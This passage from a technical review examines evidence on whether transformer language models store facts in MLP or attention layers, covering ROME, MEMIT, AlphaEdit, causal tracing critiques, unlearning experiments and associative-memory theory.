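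Another result in the same paper suggests that the fine-tuning at least partly caused the failure. Meng and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they applied a similar constrained fine-tuning to an MLP layer and left attention unchanged. The model gave the new answer 99.1% of the time on the original prompt but only 48.7% of the time on rephrased ones. A fairer test would apply the rank-one update to W_O at several layers.

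### From one fact to thousands

ROME inserts one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands of facts with a method they named MEMIT. They first focused on MLP layers because of Geva and colleagues' findings, and then used causal tracing to choose among those layers. In GPT-J, the severing test pointed to layers 3 to 8.

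For each fact, MEMIT finds the change that the residual stream needs at layer 8 and spreads it over the six layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Within each layer, let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and those of R the differences between desired and current outputs. The update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

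where C₀ plays the role of C, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, except that ROME demands W′k\* = v\* exactly and MEMIT only minimizes the error. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 0) halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The compromise makes it possible to fit many facts at once.

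Many later applications, however, involve a series of edits to the same model, and there MEMIT can fail. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, addressed this by protecting old knowledge more strictly. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and construct a projection matrix P for which P K₀ is close to zero. Then they apply ΔP instead of Δ, so that

(W + ΔP) K₀ ≈ W K₀

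and the layer's outputs for the protected facts stay nearly the same. If (0, 1) were the only protected key in the two-dimensional example, P would keep the part of an update that acts on (1, 0) and delete the rest. In practice few directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat those with very small eigenvalues in K₀K₀ᵀ as free.

The table gives results on CounterFact. In the 10,000-edit test, ROME inserted the facts one after another and MEMIT inserted them together.

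| Method | Model and number of edits | New answer preferred | Same, rephrased prompt | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J, 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | GPT-J, 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B, 2,000 in sequence | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B, 2,000 in sequence | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

These large improvements help explain why the approach spread. But all three methods edit MLP matrices, so comparing them shows how best to edit an MLP matrix but doesn't test whether editing an attention matrix would have worked as well.

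In an appendix to the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues directly compare edits to attention layers with edits to MLP layers. They report that edits to early or late attention layers performed considerably worse. This supports the MLP-only restriction, and the comparison is closer to like-for-like than the one in the ROME paper. But the accompanying text is only two sentences long and doesn't specify which attention matrices they changed. Edits to late MLP layers also did considerably worse than edits to layers in the critical range, so a layer's position matters as well as its type.

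### Why MLP layers are convenient

Researchers examine only MLP layers partly because of results and partly because these layers are easier to study and edit. MLP layers also hold a large share of the weights, so they are the natural choice for a researcher who has time to study only one kind of layer, though they don't necessarily store more of any particular fact.

A second advantage is that an MLP layer works on one position at a time. Its key for the Space Needle depends on a single vector, which stays fairly similar whatever comes before the name. When Meng and colleagues calculated k\* without any random preceding text, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell only from 89.2 to 86.1. The key for an attention layer's output matrix depends on which positions the heads attend to and the information at those positions. At the end of a prompt, this key may change with every new phrasing of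 the question, so a single edit is less likely to work for all of them. This could be one reason attention edits generalize poorly, in which case the poor generalization would reflect the editing method as much as where knowledge is stored.

MLP layers are also easier to break into a small number of parts. Most neurons in Geva and colleagues' model are inactive on a typical input, so a layer's output is already a sum over a minority of its value vectors. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that such vectors are nearly as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few interpretable vectors.

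Researchers can also train a transcoder, a wider and sparser network that imitates an MLP layer. The transcoder only has to learn a function from one vector to another. An attention layer is harder to imitate because its output depends on many positions and on the weights that the heads assign to them.

### A premise that papers cite

As the methods improved, their starting assumption, that MLP layers store knowledge, needed less and less defence. Dai and colleagues called it a hypothesis, and the ROME paper devoted half its experiments to it. By 2024, Fang and colleagues could write that researchers often interpret the MLP matrix as a memory, and that this interpretation had led researchers to modify MLP layers in most editing methods. Liu and colleagues call the usual practice winner-takes-all, because editors change only the MLP layers if those show the largest effect, even when attention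 also has a substantial effect.

A recent example is *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studies what happens when someone edits a model in several domains in turn, and measures how much the protected directions of one domain restrict edits in the next. To explain where to edit, the paper says only that, "following prior work", one can interpret the MLP as a key-value memory, citing Geva and colleagues and the ROME and MEMIT papers.

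This choice saves work in a study of how edits interfere with one another. But Liang and colleagues have in mind updates to safety-related behaviour and sentiment classification as well as facts. The cited experiments covered text patterns and simple statements about a subject, such as the city a building is in. Meng and colleagues stated in the ROME paper that they hadn't investigated even logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

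Some papers both cite earlier work to justify focusing on MLP layers and test that choice. In *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) want a model to forget harmful information, and they start from the statement that most knowledge "is believed to reside within MLP layers". To check whether focusing on these layers suits their purpose, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget harmful answers by changing all its weights, only the MLP weights, or everything except the MLP weights. The MLP-only version best resisted a jailbreak attack and best preserved the model's general ability.

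This supports their decision to train only MLP layers. They also read it as agreeing with earlier research on where knowledge resides, but that goes beyond the experiment, which shows which weights are best to change for this purpose. The three versions also differ in how many weights they train, not just in which ones.

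## Does a successful MLP edit show that the fact was stored there?

The case for storage in MLP layers often takes the form of a short argument:

1. Causal tracing shows that restoring the MLP outputs in certain layers brings back the model's answer.
2. Rewriting an MLP matrix in one of those layers changes the answer.
3. Therefore, the fact was in that matrix.

A successful MLP edit is evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer only if edits to other layers would have been less likely to succeed. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time in the layer that stores a fact and 96% of the time in layers that don't. By Bayes' theorem, a success multiplies the odds that the fact was in the edited layer by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. That would raise a 50% probability to 50.8%. If edits elsewhere succeeded 10% of the time, a success would raise it to 91%.

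### Edits work in almost every layer

The experiments of Hase and colleagues suggest that the real situation is closer to the first case. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly and ran causal tracing on the MLP layers for each one, restoring five layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one layer at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

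rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, scores 87.5%. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6, its default layer in GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing after averaging over many facts, and the averages agreed. But for many individual facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If edits work because they reach the stored fact, ROME should do best at layer 6 on the facts that tracing places there. Instead, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

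When nearly all edits score close to 100%, little variation is left for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on rephrased prompts or on side effects for similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a different dataset.

They also tried four other editing problems, some of which resemble causal tracing more closely:

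- Tracing reversal: make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact erasure: lower the probability of the correct answer.
- Fact amplification: raise the probability of the correct answer.
- Fact forcing: raise the probability of the correct answer while the subject is noisy, as it is in causal tracing.

The paper tested each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance in edit success. It helped most clearly, at about 3%, with fact forcing by fine-tuning, but fact forcing has little practical use. It is more surprising that tracing explained so little for erasure, since knowing where a fact is ought to help most when the aim is to delete it.

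Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. Their tentative explanation for the difference is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit to one layer may override what five or ten others have added.

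They still credit tracing with helping to reveal the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence even for this claim.

Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLP layers, so they compared MLP layers with one another and not with attention. But Wang and Veitch's optimized edits to random attention heads showed that the problem isn't specific to MLP layers. Heads selected with probes kept a slight advantage over random ones on multiple-choice scores, but not on the answers the model wrote itself. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may matter more to what the model "knows" than to what it writes, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence of location.

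More recent results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces a tool for exploring edits, shows that the traced layer can depend on the prompt's wording. Tracing the Eiffel Tower's location placed "Paris" at layer 16 for a prompt ending "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. These are only a few examples, but they pose a difficulty for a method that edits one layer and should work for every phrasing.

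*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In one model, LLaDA, edits worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects (rank correlation 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Both figures compare layers, not individual facts, so even the 0.98 correlation is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found.

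### How an edit can use a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a mechanism that would explain these results. Their toy network has three hidden units, H1, H2 and H3. For an input x, the activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3 = x

Only H3 carries the input's effect to the output. H1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. H2 could change the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

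Now take the activations for the input 1, which are (1, 0, 1), and patch them with those for the input 5, which are (5, 0, 5). Instead of replacing all three numbers, change only the part that lies along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

patched = target + (v · source − v · target) v

The two projections on v differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in H1 to activate H2, although neither normally contributes anything. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network represents its input in v.

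This can easily happen in MLP layers. In the GPT-2 model that Makelov and colleagues studied, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but an output of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from the output. They searched the eighth MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name comes first in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. They even found such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the directions can't depend on anything the layer has learned.

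They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP activation could change the model's answer from one city to another, but patching the entire activation had a negligible effect.

ROME edits a matrix W that multiplies a vector of activations m. Its rank-one edit replaces W with W + abᵀ, which adds (b · m) a to the output. Removing a component of m can change the output in about the same way. If W is unchanged and m loses its component along some vector v, becoming m − (v · m) v, the output changes by −(v · m) Wv. This is about the same as the change from the edit if Wv points in the direction of a and −v · m is proportional to b · m with the right scale. W maps many directions to zero, so any of them can be added to v to match b without changing Wv.

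This intervention closely matched the effects of ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a range that begins just above layer 18, where Meng and colleagues made their edits. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of v that W ignores, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They also showed that any successful patch along one direction has a corresponding rank-one edit with the same effect at that token. Rank-one edits should therefore exist in many MLP layers whether or not those layers recall the fact. A successful edit still serves its purpose, which is to change the model, but it doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

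Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop the method for finding such directions, disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they object to the word "illusion" and argue that these directions simply reflect how networks distribute information. They also note that in the name task, patches to MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. This objection is weaker for factual recall, where the patches did change the answer.

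Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1), which is H3. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the removal also shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original implementation rescales it to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same steps. Because the toy network has only one output number, the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one there, so this example doesn't settle the dispute.

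Wu and colleagues would treat confirmed cases as evidence of latent causal structure. This is a weaker claim than saying the fact was stored there, because latent structure may play no part when the model answers normally.

### Is the thing that changed a fact?

Even if an edit changes something the layer stored, what it changes may not be a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for plural determiners and another for singular ones. The search returned the plural neuron for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun, and both neurons were as sharply localized as the neurons found for facts.

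Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. The intervention also rarely changed the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. In the most affected test, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

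ROME changes the model's answers much more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that its effects are narrow. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still called Rome the capital of Italy when prompted about the city. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". ROME succeeded on at least 96% of the statements it targeted but did much worse on reversed or synonymous versions. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of "token expression" and that understanding knowledge will require studying attention as well.

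Someone who believes that MLP layers store facts could accept most of these results. A model might store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, in which case changing one would leave the other intact even if both were in MLP layers. Finding grammar in MLP neurons also doesn't show that facts are somewhere else. And the narrow effects may be partly due to the editing method. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit instead of relying on causal tracing. It reports better results than other methods that first locate a fact and then edit it, including on whether a change carries over to other names for the subject and to logical consequences.

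Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues expect knowledge of a fact to survive a change of wording, whereas Dai and colleagues required only that a few neurons affect a particular answer. Neither a looser definition nor better edits would repair the original argument, because even a better edit shows only where intervention works.

### Unlearning as a test of location

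Inserting a new answer may override the old one without erasing it. Unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular information, is a stricter test. If the weights no longer hold a fact, that fact should be hard to recover by repairing other parts of the model or retraining it on different facts.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B to unlearn ten well-known concepts each. They then restored parts of the original model, five consecutive layers at a time, and compared the scores that each version gave to possible next tokens:

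recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's scores, so a recovery of 1 means that the unlearning has disappeared.

| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors in MLP layers | Below 0.001 |
| Outputs of attention layers | Above 0.3 |
| Activations of MLP neurons in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
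| Attention outputs and MLP activations together | Above 0.9 at best |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the model retrieves knowledge but left the knowledge itself intact in the value vectors. The first claim is well supported. The second is not, because although restoring the original value vectors recovered almost none of the unlearned knowledge, this doesn't show that the vectors held it. If unlearning barely changed them, restoring them would make little difference whatever they contained. Hong and colleagues assume, based on earlier research, that value vectors store facts.

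The rows of the table also involve different kinds of intervention. Value vectors are weights, whereas restored activations reflect everything the original model computed earlier, including the output of its attention layers. Activations in the last few layers are also close to the model's output, so it isn't surprising that restoring them recovers so much. Hong and colleagues found that restoring attention helped restore the MLP activations in the final layers.

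Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compare locations more directly in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They suspected that causal tracing favours components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Training those components might hide the fact without removing it, so they looked for the layers that retrieve it. Using a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained linear probes to read an athlete's sport from the residual stream and chose the MLP layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, where the answers are too varied for such probes, they used a form of activation patching to find MLP layers that feed the components that produce the answer.

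They then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give false answers, changing only the selected components. For comparison, they trained components selected by causal tracing, random components, all MLP layers, random MLP layers, and the whole model. Apart from the models in which they trained all MLP layers or every weight, most had the same number of trainable weights.

When Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, only the edits to fact-lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. To measure how much of the old knowledge remained, they retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Probes on early layers also still predicted the true sport with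 almost 100% accuracy after edits based on causal tracing.

Guo and colleagues say this qualifies Hase and colleagues' conclusion. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but argue that a better account of the mechanism is a useful guide. Their result is the strongest evidence here that particular MLP layers matter for facts, because random MLP layers and MLP layers chosen by causal tracing did worse. However, they considered only MLP layers as candidates for fact lookup, so they couldn't have found any lookup done by attention heads. The advantage of choosing layers by mechanism also depended on the task. When they changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most choices of components worked about equally well. On CounterFact, retraining recovered little with any method, so that test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

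Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, did include attention. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to forget invented personal details and other documents, changing only its first six blocks. The table's first two columns give the model's scores on questions about what it should forget and what it should keep. The third gives its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which it scored 0.51 before unlearning.

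| Layers trained in the first six blocks | Should forget | Should keep | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.472 |
| MLP only | 0.292 | 0.839 | 0.477 |
| Both | 0.147 | 0.946 | 0.410 |

Agrawal and Huang recommend training only the MLP layers because this removes much of the information and preserves general ability. But it also damaged more of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep than training only the attention layers did. MLP-only training may therefore remove more of the target information partly because it changes the model more, as MLP layers have more weights to change. Training both removed the most and kept almost as much as training attention alone, which is hard to explain if attention has no role.

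How well unlearning works also depends on how much a model's representations of different information overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and algorithms fixed and varies only the model. With all three algorithms it tests, models with less overlap can forget more while losing less of what they should keep. An attempt to remove a fact from a layer may therefore fail because the fact shares structure with others, rather than because it is stored elsewhere.

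All these studies have to infer where the information was stored. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing the location in advance. The researchers trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorize the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. For each group, training could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, which included both attention and MLP weights. The researchers then applied existing unlearning methods to three of the groups and checked which weights changed.

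The measure scores each weight by how unlearning changed it, then gives the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set scores higher than one from outside it. Chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515, while a comparison method given the right weights to change reached 0.915. AlphaEdit changes only MLP output matrices, so it couldn't have altered details stored in attention weights, but it was no more precise within the matrices it edited.

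Yet SimNPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the method that was given the right weights. This is a counterexample to the argument from editing, since the researchers knew where the information was, and the model stopped giving it after changes that largely ignored that location. The methods differed more when the researchers trained the models on other people's details and counted how many of the suppressed addresses came back. The fewest came back with the method that was given the right weights, although SimNPO did equally well on phone and driver's licence numbers. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary training may not confine information to such a well-defined set of weights, in which case there may be no precise location to find.

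## How much of factual recall do attention layers account for?

Boglioni and colleagues could choose where their models kept information, which nobody does for an ordinary language model. Attention weights are clearly able to hold facts. When a trained model recalls a fact, experiments suggest that its attention layers do more than copy a finished answer, but how much more seems to vary between model families and between tests.

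### What attention weights could hold

A single matrix can serve as a memory for facts. Give the i-th fact a random input vector eᵢ and a random output vector uᵢ, each with d dimensions and length one. The matrix

W = Σᵢ uᵢ eᵢᵀ

then stores all the pairs at once, because multiplying it by one of the inputs gives

W eᵢ = uᵢ + Σⱼ (eⱼ · eᵢ) uⱼ, for all j other than i

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is noise, which is small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With N facts, the right answer scores about 1 and the noise in any other answer's score is about √N / d. If d is 1,600, as in GPT-2 XL, and the matrix stores 100,000 facts, the noise is about 0.2. The memory starts to fail only as N approaches d², the number of weights in the matrix.

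Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove this up to logarithmic factors, and show that the capacity of an MLP layer also grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. They then consider a task closer to factual recall. A prompt contains one subject token, such as "France", and one relation token, such as "capital", among many irrelevant tokens, and a one-layer transformer has to produce the answer. They construct two solutions to this task.

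In the attention-only solution, the query and key matrices make the heads attend only to the subject and the relation. The value and output matrices map each of these tokens to the sum of the vectors for all its possible answers. "France" contributes the vectors for Paris and the French president, while "capital" contributes the vectors for Paris, Ottawa, Cairo and all the other capitals. Paris scores highest because it is the only answer that both tokens contribute.

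In the other solution, the attention layer adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP layer turns each such sum into the right answer. As the number of facts grows, this solution needs more MLP weights, while the attention-only solution needs more attention weights. Unlike attention, the MLP layer can't do this task alone, because the model still needs enough attention weights to find the relevant tokens.

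Nichani and colleagues also trained models on the task. With 1,024 facts (32 subjects and 32 relations), models with fewer MLP weights could still reach nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention weights, and vice versa. Across many model shapes, the number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights. This suggests the models stored facts in both kinds of layer.

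It can be hard to say where such a memory keeps a particular fact, as a small example by Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, demonstrates. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia. Bernard was born in Singapore and still lives there, and Colin was born in Malaysia and still lives there. A single attention head can answer all six questions about them if its value and output matrices assign these scores:

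| Token | Score for Malaysia | Score for Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

The head attends equally to the person and the relation, so it averages their two rows. For "Bernard lives in", the averages are 1 for Malaysia and 2 for Singapore, so the model correctly answers Singapore. For "Astrid born in", they are 0 and 1, so it again correctly answers Singapore. Astrid's row contains only zeros, so this answer comes entirely from the "born in" row, which favours Singapore by default. Changing her row to (4, 0) would still switch the answer to Malaysia, so the edit would succeed even though the row held no information about her.

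Wong also trained small attention layers on random databases of up to 200 facts. Enlarging the value and output matrices improved accuracy more than enlarging the query and key matrices. This makes sense if the value and output matrices hold the associations while the query and key matrices only select where to read. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) proves that one attention layer with H heads of dimension h can memorize at least H × h + d arbitrary associations, or 210 for 20 heads when h and d are both 10. In the paper's experiments, trained models memorized considerably more than this minimum, and their capacity grew with the square of h.

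*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that language models can store an average of 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, the 1.34 billion attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B would have room for about 2.7 billion bits. However, the estimate is an average over all of a model's weights, so it can't show whether the attention weights store that much.

The theoretical case for MLP storage has also become stronger. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for setting an MLP's weights so that it stores F facts. The number of weights needed grows in proportion to F log F, the slowest growth possible. In tests, the most efficient version needed between 10 and 104 times fewer weights than the MLP construction of Nichani and colleagues, but about 6 to 10 times more than MLPs trained in the ordinary way.

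They also found that an MLP layer can store every fact correctly and still fail inside a transformer, because the attention layer gives it a slightly inaccurate version of the subject's vector. This error grows with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt, so the MLP layer has to score the right answer well above its competitors. The number of facts the model can recall therefore depends on attention, even when the MLP layer is designed to store all of them.

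Garcia and colleagues then edited facts in their one-layer transformer by replacing its whole MLP layer with one that stored the revised set. When they changed 10% of the facts, this method scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing quality, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit. But they had trained the transformer around a frozen MLP layer that already contained the facts, so the experiment can't show that MLP layers hold the facts in ordinary models.

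The same applies to all the small models in this research. They show what each kind of layer can store, but not what it does store after training on ordinary text. The tasks consist of arbitrary facts with single-token names, and the attention layers are not needed for anything else. In a large language model, the same attention weights are also used for grammar, copying and much else. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models store facts in a similar way.

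### MLP layers enrich the subject, attention selects the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of recall in trained models. It studies GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

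"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) first blocked attention from the last position to selected earlier ones, over several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

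Next, they examined what information about the subject is available by the time attention moves it to the last position. They converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into scores for every vocabulary item and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject.

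Most of this information came from MLP layers. When Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token to zero, the share of related tokens in GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. This strongly supports the view that MLP layers supply much of a model's knowledge about a subject, and extends it to lower layers than those ROME edits.

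But attention was more important for extracting the particular fact the model needed about the subject. For 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the model's eventual answer as its highest-scoring token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before the attention layers read it, so these layers did more than pass on a top-ranked answer.

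This goes against the simplest version of the hypothesis in the ROME paper, in which attention only copies what MLP layers have recalled. But attention also relied on what earlier MLP layers had computed. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an early-layer version of the subject's vector, the rate at which they extracted answers fell by up to 50%.

Some of the associations were visible in the attention heads' weights. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices by the token embeddings gives a score for every pair of vocabulary items. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer ranked among a head's top ten matches for one of the subject's tokens, out of about 50,000 vocabulary items. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, and some of the heads that appeared most often encoded hundreds of them.

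A search over many heads will find some matches by chance, so it needs controls. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) looks for whole relations instead of single facts. For the relation "country to capital", it takes pairs such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo, and calculates how often the capital is among the head's highest-scoring matches for the country. A head counts as implementing the relation if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, a threshold chosen after looking at randomly initialized heads.

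They then removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for a relation and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads. The table shows accuracy for three relations in Pythia 12B.

| Relation | All heads present | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Object to category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

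Removing the heads for capitals left accuracy on other relations unchanged, at about 0.9. Removing a relation's heads often did less damage in Llama-3.1 models, but for 9 of 11 relations it still did more damage than the control tests. The correlation between a head's weight-based score and its actual output also varied by relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.85 for capitals but below 0.5 for matching products with companies.

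Elhelo and Geva's calculation uses only the attention weights and the vectors for individual tokens, so it shows that attention heads in trained models can map "France" to "Paris" without an MLP layer. A head could do this without a separate entry for each capital. If the vectors for countries and capitals are arranged in a similar way, a single matrix could move every country's vector close to its capital's, and the individual facts would be partly in the token vectors.

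### Early attention in Qwen models

Geva and colleagues tested only two models, both of them similar to those in the original causal tracing work. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the model could complete. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further. The study ran three tests at the last token of the subject:

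- Restoration: causal tracing, with the clean output of one attention or MLP layer restored at a time.
- Severing: the severing test from the ROME paper, which measures how much of the restored effect disappears when selected attention or MLP layers are frozen.
- Knockout: set the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero. Then count how many of the model's top 50 tokens are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

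In the restoration test, early MLP layers had a larger effect than attention layers in most GPT and Llama models, which agrees with earlier work. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, early attention layers also had a large effect, which was the most prominent feature in the smaller models. Knocking out early attention also caused a large drop in related tokens in most Qwen models.

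Severing gave a different result. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each module's restoration effects were most concentrated, and measured how much of the effect was lost:

| Model | Loss when severing attention | Loss when severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

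By this test, the Qwen models depend on MLP layers about as much as Llama does, and hardly at all on attention. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention because information can take another route when one attention layer is unavailable. An MLP layer works on a single position, so severing it interrupts the computation more directly. They consider the knockout test more reliable because it completely removes the outputs of several layers.

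That is plausible, but the tests also measure different things. As in the ROME paper, severing can't show what earlier attention layers had already contributed to the restored state. If the attention layers in a Qwen model make their contribution in the first few blocks and MLP layers then respond to it, restoring early attention should help a lot, severing attention after that point should do little, and severing the MLP layers should do great damage. Choe and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

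The results support the claim that early attention matters more in Qwen models than in most GPT and Llama models. They give less support to the stronger claim that Qwen models store facts in attention instead of MLP layers, since severing MLP layers removed more than 80% of the effect in Qwen models too. In an appendix, Choe and colleagues say that both kinds of layer contribute in the larger Qwen models.

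Results also vary within model families. Early attention had a marked effect in GPT-2 Large. Llama-3.2-3B showed no clear attention effect in the restoration test but a clear one in the knockout test, and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results. A conclusion from one model and one test may therefore not hold for a closely related model.

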